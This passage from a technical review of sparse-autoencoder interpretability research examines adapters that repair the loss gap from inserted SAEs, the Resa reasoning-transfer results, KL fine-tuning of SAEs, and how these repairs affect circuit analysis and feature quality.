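| MMLU, 27B | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| HellaSwag, 2B | 50.9 | 52.1 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag, 9B | 58.3 | 59.6 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| HellaSwag, 27B | 61.0 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 65.5 |

Inserting the SAE into the 2B model lowered its MMLU score by 5.1 points, and the adapters restored 1.6 of them, or 31 percent. They restored 26 percent of the drop for the 9B model and 33 percent for the 27B model, though the 27B figure is very uncertain because the gain was 0.4 points, no larger than one standard error. On HellaSwag, the adapters restored 29, 45 and 40 percent of the drop for the 2B, 9B and 27B models, respectively. These shares are broadly in line with the 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap that the adapters closed on Gemma Scope SAEs.

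The last column of the table matters to anyone who keeps the adapters after removing the SAE. Chen and colleagues conclude that adaptation does not harm general capability, and most of the scores support that conclusion. The main exception is the 9B model's MMLU score, which fell from 70.0 to 68.8. That drop is about twice the standard error of the difference if the two scores are independent, so it may be real. The small increases elsewhere are weaker evidence that the adapters improved the model.

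TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adds little because its scores have standard errors of about 1.6 points. With the SAE inserted, the adapters raised all four TruthfulQA scores for the 2B and 9B models. For the 27B model, three of the four fell:

- BLEU, from 40.9 to 38.9
- ROUGE-1, from 41.0 to 38.3
- ROUGE-2, from 37.1 to 35.3

All three scores compare the wording of the same generated answers with true and false reference answers, so they are closer to one unfavorable result than to three independent ones. The fourth score, from a multiple-choice version, rose from 30.2 to 31.5.

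### Resa: removing the autoencoder after training

At the University of Southern California, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, used nearly the same procedure for a different purpose. They wanted to improve a model's reasoning, and they removed the SAE once the adapters were ready. Their target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The method has three steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on the activations of a source model as it reads questions with verified final answers but no worked solutions.
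2. Train rank-32 adapters around the frozen SAE in the target model, with the same KL objective that Chen and colleagues used.
3. Remove the SAE and test the target model with the adapters alone.

Scores are averages over six mathematics and science tests. Tina-STILL is a version of the same base model that had already undergone reinforcement learning.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 41.18 |
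| Tina-STILL | 48.16 |
| Adapters, with an SAE tuned on Tina-STILL | 47.28 |
| Adapters, with an SAE trained on the base model | 48.06 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers, no SAE | 39.00 |

The adapted models performed nearly as well as models trained with reinforcement learning, at a training cost of about one dollar. Wang and colleagues argue that the SAE captures features involved in reasoning and that the adapters build them into the target model. They consider the SAE essential because fine-tuning without it failed.

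That control removes the SAE but also changes the training objective, so the drop to 39.00 doesn't show what the SAE contributes. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to give the final answer without reasoning first, which could easily damage a model that depends on long reasoning. The KL objective instead pulls the model toward its original predictions.

Other results in the paper count against the idea that reasoning features are transferred. An SAE trained from scratch on the untuned base model led to a score of 48.06, compared with 47.36 for one trained from scratch on Tina-STILL, so the source model's reinforcement learning was unnecessary. Wang and colleagues also counted the "reasoning features" in each layer, meaning latents that fire only on the markers around the model's reasoning. The SAE from layer 18, which had none, gave the best score of the 26 layers compared. The four layers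 with no such latents averaged 47.4, and the eleven with three or more averaged 47.0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer's count predicts its score poorly, but argue that the distributions of counts and scores across layers have similar shapes.

The scores are noisy because some of the tests are very short. Each of the two AIME mathematics tests has 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points on that test and about 0.6 points on the six-test average. The model that scored 47.28 improved only because it got 13 more answers right on the two AIME tests and the 40-question AMC test. Its average over the three larger tests fell slightly. The model that scored 48.06 improved more widely, including by 4.4 points on the 500-question MATH500.

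Wang and colleagues also report the best of several checkpoints, chosen by the same test scores. The 48.06 model's four checkpoints scored 48.06, 44.22, 46.91 and 45.60, an average of 46.2. The 47.28 model's four checkpoints have the same average. Choosing the best checkpoint therefore added one or two points, but it cannot explain the whole gain, because only one of the more than 200 checkpoints of adapted models in the appendices scored below the base model's 41.18.

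The size of the improvement thus depends heavily on whether 41.18 is a fair baseline. The adapted models' scores on GPQA Diamond (198 questions) and Minerva (272 questions) seem to be in each other's columns, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers only if the columns are swapped. The base model's percentages do so without a swap. This doesn't affect the averages, but it suggests that the base model was evaluated separately. Running it several times alongside the adapted models would be an easy way to check the baseline.

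If the gain is real, the SAE's specific latents may still have little to do with it. The adapters learn to compensate for the SAE's errors, and they keep doing so after the SAE is removed. This overcorrection might happen to improve the model's reasoning. One way to test this is to replace the SAE during training with a random one, or with noise as large as the SAE's error. If that produced the same gain, the improvement would come from training the model to withstand a disturbance, regardless of what the SAE had learned. *Resa* does not include such a control. Training with the same objective and no SAE would not test the idea, because the model would start out identical to its target, so the KL divergence would be zero and the adapters would have nothing to learn.

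## What error the adapters correct, and whether to change the model or the autoencoder

Training on KL divergence pushes the adapters to match the original model's predictions but doesn't constrain how they do it. They might repair the activations soon after the SAE, or they might reach similar predictions through different computations in later layers, which Braun and colleagues saw signs of in end-to-end SAEs. Chen and colleagues' analyses of single layers, activations and individual tokens suggest that the repair happens early.

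### Where the adapters make the correction

Adapting only the layer directly after the SAE gave 88 percent of the improvement from adapting all later layers. For example, if adapters on all later layers closed 40 percent of a loss gap, adapters on the next layer alone would close about 35 percent. With an SAE after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, adapting only the next layer would cut the trainable parameters at rank 64 from 41.5 million to 3.2 million. Most of the improvement apparently doesn't require coordinated changes to the rest of the model.

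Adaptation also moved later activations slightly closer to those of the original model. If the adapters had reached the same predictions through different computations, the activations should have moved further away, as they did with end-to-end SAEs. This difference from end-to-end SAEs makes sense because the adapters work with a reconstruction that is already close to the original activation and cannot change how the decoder builds it. But the activations moved only slightly, while the loss gap fell by a third to a half, so most of the distortion probably remains and the adapters correct the part that affects the output. An average distance also can't rule out that the adapted model computes one particular behavior differently.

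The average loss fell, but the loss rose on 37 percent of tokens. Some of these increases would occur even if the adapters fully corrected the SAE's error. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.20, and the SAE's error raises it to 0.30. Adapters that bring it back to 0.22 increase the loss on that token while moving the model closer to the original. On other tokens, the adapters may move the model further from the original. Measuring the KL divergence from the original model on each token would separate the two cases, which matters for anyone studying a behavior that depends on a few specific tokens.

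### Fine-tuning the autoencoder instead

If one layer can fix most of the error, it may be easier to fix it in the SAE. Adam Karvonen, who also led the work on SAEBench, tested this in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* in March 2025. The SAE trains on reconstruction as usual, and for the last 25 million tokens the loss becomes

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y)\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y)}$$

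Karvonen recalculated $\alpha$ for every batch, so the two terms always have equal size and the total stays on the scale of the original reconstruction loss. Sparsity penalties tuned for ordinary training therefore need little adjustment. A fixed $\alpha$ would need retuning for each SAE, because the ratio between the two raw losses varied from 50 to 1,000 across models and layers. Training on KL divergence alone reached almost the same loss but reconstructed activations much less accurately, so keeping the reconstruction term has little effect on the loss.

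The short fine-tuning closed 20 to 50 percent of the loss gap, similar to the 30 to 55 percent that Chen and colleagues reported for adapters on other SAEs. Karvonen also trained TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat SAEs trained end-to-end from the start, in about half the time. With 20, they did worse and had not converged.

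End-to-end training therefore took only about twice as long for the same number of tokens. This supports the suspicion that much of the adapters' twentyfold speed advantage arose because the end-to-end run was untuned and learned slowly. The ratio grows when researchers train many SAEs at once. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training needs up to 48 times as much computation to run the language model. A factor of 4 comes from the extra passes through the model, 2 from running it to the end instead of stopping halfway, and 6 from the fact that the SAEs can't share activations.

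Karvonen then compared several ways of repairing one finished SAE, a TopK SAE with 80 active latents after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| What changes | Improvement relative to fine-tuning the whole SAE |
|---|---|
| Adapters on all model layers | Slightly smaller |
| Adapters only after the SAE | Much smaller |
| Low-rank linear correction after the SAE | About 60 percent |
| Small MLP correction after the SAE | About 60 percent |
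| Rank-2 adapter on the SAE's own weights | More than half |

The comparison between adapters and SAE fine-tuning was uneven. Karvonen used rank-16 adapters, while Chen and colleagues used rank 64 in the comparable runs. If Karvonen's adapters covered the same seven matrices per layer, they had about 21 million trainable parameters across the whole model, or 10 million when only the layers after the SAE were adapted. The SAE has about 302 million. Both methods also started from the same learning rate, which may not suit both. SAE fine-tuning's narrow win over all-layer adapters could easily disappear if the adapters had rank 64.

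The clear win over adapters placed only after the SAE is harder to attribute to rank. A rank-2 adapter on both SAE matrices captured more than half of the gain with only about 270,000 parameters. The correction's place in the computation seems to matter more than its parameter count.

When Karvonen fine-tuned the SAE and then trained a linear or MLP correction on top, the correction barely improved the loss further. He concludes that SAEs trained on reconstruction share an error that several methods can easily remove.

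### Why the corrections overlap

For the linear correction, the overlap follows from algebra. The correction adds $UV\hat{x}$ to the reconstruction, where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices like those of a low-rank adapter. Substituting the decoder's formula for $\hat{x}$ gives

$$(I + UV)(W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}) = W'_{dec}\,z + b'_{dec}$$

$$W'_{dec} = (I + UV)W_{dec}, \qquad b'_{dec} = (I + UV)b_{dec}$$

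Adding $UV\hat{x}$ to an SAE's output $\hat{x}$ gives an ordinary SAE with the same encoder and a new decoder. Suppose the SAE shrinks every activation's component along a unit vector $u$ by 20 percent, so that a component of 10 becomes 8. Setting $U = 0.25u$ and $V = u^\top$ restores it to 10. Increasing the components of the decoder's directions and bias along $u$ by 25 percent has the same effect.

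Fine-tuning the SAE can therefore reproduce any linear correction, and once it has found a good decoder, adding a linear correction helps little. A linear correction can't reproduce everything fine-tuning can do, because it applies the same linear map to all 65,000 latent directions and has at most $2304^2$, or 5.3 million, free parameters even at full rank. Fine-tuning can change each direction separately, using 151 million parameters in the decoder alone, and can also change the encoder. This difference is consistent with the 60 percent figure. The MLP correction is nonlinear and has no equivalent decoder, but it did no better than the linear correction, so the easily corrected part of the error seems to be mostly linear.

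Adapters in the language model can imitate such a correction, up to a point. If a weight matrix $W$ reads the corrected reconstruction, its output is

$$W(I + UV)\hat{x} = W\hat{x} + (WU)V\hat{x}$$

An adapter with $A = WU$ and $B = V$ produces the same output from the uncorrected reconstruction. In Gemma 2 the match is only approximate, even in the first attention sublayer, because the model rescales the residual stream before each sublayer and the correction would change the scale.

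The equivalence weakens after the first sublayer, because the stream is then the sum of $\hat{x}$ and the sublayers' outputs, and an adapter acts on the whole sum. More importantly, the residual path carries $\hat{x}$ to the final layer without passing it through any weight matrix. A new decoder changes $\hat{x}$ directly, whereas adapters change only what the attention and MLP sublayers read from the stream and add to it, so they can offset an error in $\hat{x}$ but cannot remove it.

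This helps explain the single-layer result. An adapted next layer can write a correction into the stream, and all layers after it then read the improved version. If adapters only adjusted how each layer reads the stream, every later layer would need its own. Adapters before the SAE can also influence which latents fire, as can fine-tuning the SAE's encoder, but adapters placed only after the SAE cannot.

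None of this identifies the common error. One candidate is error along the dominant direction in some models' activations. When Delisle and Tan restored that direction, the added loss fell by only 4.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B, far less than in Qwen-2.5-7B, their most favorable case. Their SAEs differ from Karvonen's, but a single high-variance direction is unlikely to account for most of the repairable error in Gemma.

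A more plausible explanation is the mismatch that Braun and colleagues identified between a direction's variance and its effect on the output. Brief KL training could then improve accuracy along a few directions that later layers depend on, while reducing it along others. To test this, one could measure which directions the fine-tuned decoder stretches and how sensitive the output is to each.

### Explaining the original model

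Karvonen objects to adapters on principle as well as on performance. Many researchers want to explain the model that people use, and adapters change that model's weights, while fine-tuning the SAE does not.

Chen and colleagues reply that anyone who inserts an SAE is already running an altered model, because every later layer works from the SAE's reconstructions. Adaptation brings this altered model's predictions closer to the original's. How strong the reply is depends on what the researcher is using the SAE for.

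Reading latents doesn't require adapters. A researcher can run the original model, pass a copy of its activations through the encoder and see which latents fire. Nothing is inserted into the model, so there is no loss gap to repair. Adapters placed only after the SAE do no harm here, but adapters in all layers would show the latents of a different model. Fine-tuning the SAE can change the encoder so that latents fire on different text, and existing labels then need checking. In three of the four SAEs that Karvonen examined, fine-tuning changed the direction of the decoder's weights more than the encoder's.

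Steering doesn't require an inserted SAE either. The formula that Chen and colleagues used works just as well on the original activation. An adapted model may be better if the goal is a model that responds well to steering, but the direct way to learn what a direction does in the original model is to steer that model. A stronger effect after adaptation could come partly from the adapters.

The reply is most convincing for circuit analysis, where researchers must either include uninterpreted error nodes or use a replacement model that runs on latents alone. Karvonen cites replacement models that substitute sparse components for the MLP layers and match the original model's output in only about half of cases. Researchers who use a replacement model have already accepted a change to the original, so they benefit from a closer match to its output.

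Adapters can create connections between latents that the original model doesn't have. A connection between latents at two layers runs through the weights between them, which after adaptation are $W + AB$, so it may exist only because of $AB$. Fine-tuning the SAE instead changes the latents but leaves the model's weights as they were. Switching off the same latents in the original model, with the error nodes kept in place, would show whether a circuit found in the adapted model also exists in the original.

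Comparing circuits before and after adaptation is also difficult. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores each circuit relative to its own replacement model, and normally compares circuits only if the replacements' losses differ by at most 0.001 nats. Adapters that close half of a 0.10-nat gap change the loss by 0.05 nats, fifty times that limit. A circuit could therefore be smaller in the adapted model because it is scored against a different computation, rather than because it is a better explanation.

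The low-rank linear correction is a good compromise for circuit work with a single SAE. It leaves the language model's weights and the encoder unchanged, so every latent fires exactly as before, and it gives about 60 percent of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole SAE.

Google DeepMind chose to change the SAE. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind fine-tuned "a select few" of them with a version of Karvonen's method that has an adjustable weight on the KL term. Changing the SAE is practical for a public collection because users can keep working with the standard model.

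Shortly after Chen and colleagues released their paper, Peter Lai, who had co-authored the earlier experiments that trained models and SAEs together, called their approach more practical than his own. He added that it was missing a way for SAE features and model weights to "inform each other without needing to freeze one at a time."

Training the model and SAE together could start from finished versions of both and so avoid pretraining. Karvonen's combined repairs suggest that this might not lower the loss much further, although those were short runs that changed one component after the other. Joint training would also remove the safeguard of freezing one side, which anchors either the model's computation or the meaning of the latents. Unless the training also penalizes changes to the activations, it could produce a new code that predicts text well but describes neither the original model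 nor the original latents.

### Lower KL divergence and better features

Both repairs are meant to bring the model's output closer to the original model's, but that doesn't guarantee more meaningful latents. For example, the linear correction lowers the loss even though every latent still fires on exactly the same text.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Its SAE for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct works on a different layer for each token, chosen by how strongly that layer influences the prediction. Inserting the SAE lowered the model's loss by 0.20 nats, but the KL divergence from the original model was 495 on the paper's scale, compared with 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Zeng, Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned only the decoder on reconstruction and KL divergence. They froze the encoder, so each latent fired when it had before. The model's output became much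 closer to the original's, with a KL divergence of 98, but its predictions got worse, with a loss 0.07 nats above the original's.

Karvonen looked for changes in the latents by running SAEBench on SAEs before and after 15 million tokens of fine-tuning. The results depended on the type of SAE:

- ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and on RAVEL, the fact-editing test, but got worse at removing spurious correlations.
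- TopK SAEs changed less and less consistently. They improved on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but got worse on RAVEL and unlearning.

Chen and colleagues' adapted model also improved on the two measures that had improved for TopK SAEs. Chanin recommends against using those measures, so the agreement is weak evidence that the latents are better. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs have more room to improve because they reconstruct less accurately and their sparsity penalty shrinks active latents.

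SAEs trained end-to-end from the start reached a similar loss to the fine-tuned SAEs but scored notably lower on RAVEL, absorption, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. SAEs with similar losses can therefore have quite different latents. Karvonen suspects that the training data contributed to the lower scores, because KL training must process whole passages in order and cannot shuffle activations from many texts. Raising the batch size from 2 to 32 passages made little difference, but he tested this only during short fine-tuning. He also notes that the benchmark may favor tidy concepts over the more entangled ones that a model uses, in which case the lower scores would not mean less faithful latents.

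Evidence from MLP layers supports the same conclusion. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared two methods. The first was transcoders, which are sparse replacements for an MLP layer that predict its output from its input. The second kept only the most active of the MLP's own neurons, set the rest to zero and applied one trained linear map to the result. They trained the map on reconstruction and KL divergence, scaling the terms as Karvonen had.

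Without the map, the pruned neurons did badly on both KL divergence and reconstruction of the MLP's output. With it, their KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, although their reconstruction was still much less accurate. Adding further trained terms improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence. The map acts like the linear correction after an SAE, since it is in effect a new decoder for neurons whose activations stay the same. The comparison with transcoders gives the neurons an advantage, because the paper describes no similar KL training for the transcoders.

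The neurons had lower KL divergence but were worse units for some purposes. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated that unit most. It did for 75.6 percent of phrases with the transcoder and for almost none with the neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their highest activations, but harder to interpret across their full activation range.

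These experiments concern MLP layers, whereas Chen and colleagues trained their adapters around SAEs on the residual stream. An MLP's own neurons can serve as a baseline, and each writes a fixed direction to the stream. The residual stream has no equivalent set of sparse units, and no one has tested whether a similarly simple code plus a linear map could beat an SAE there.
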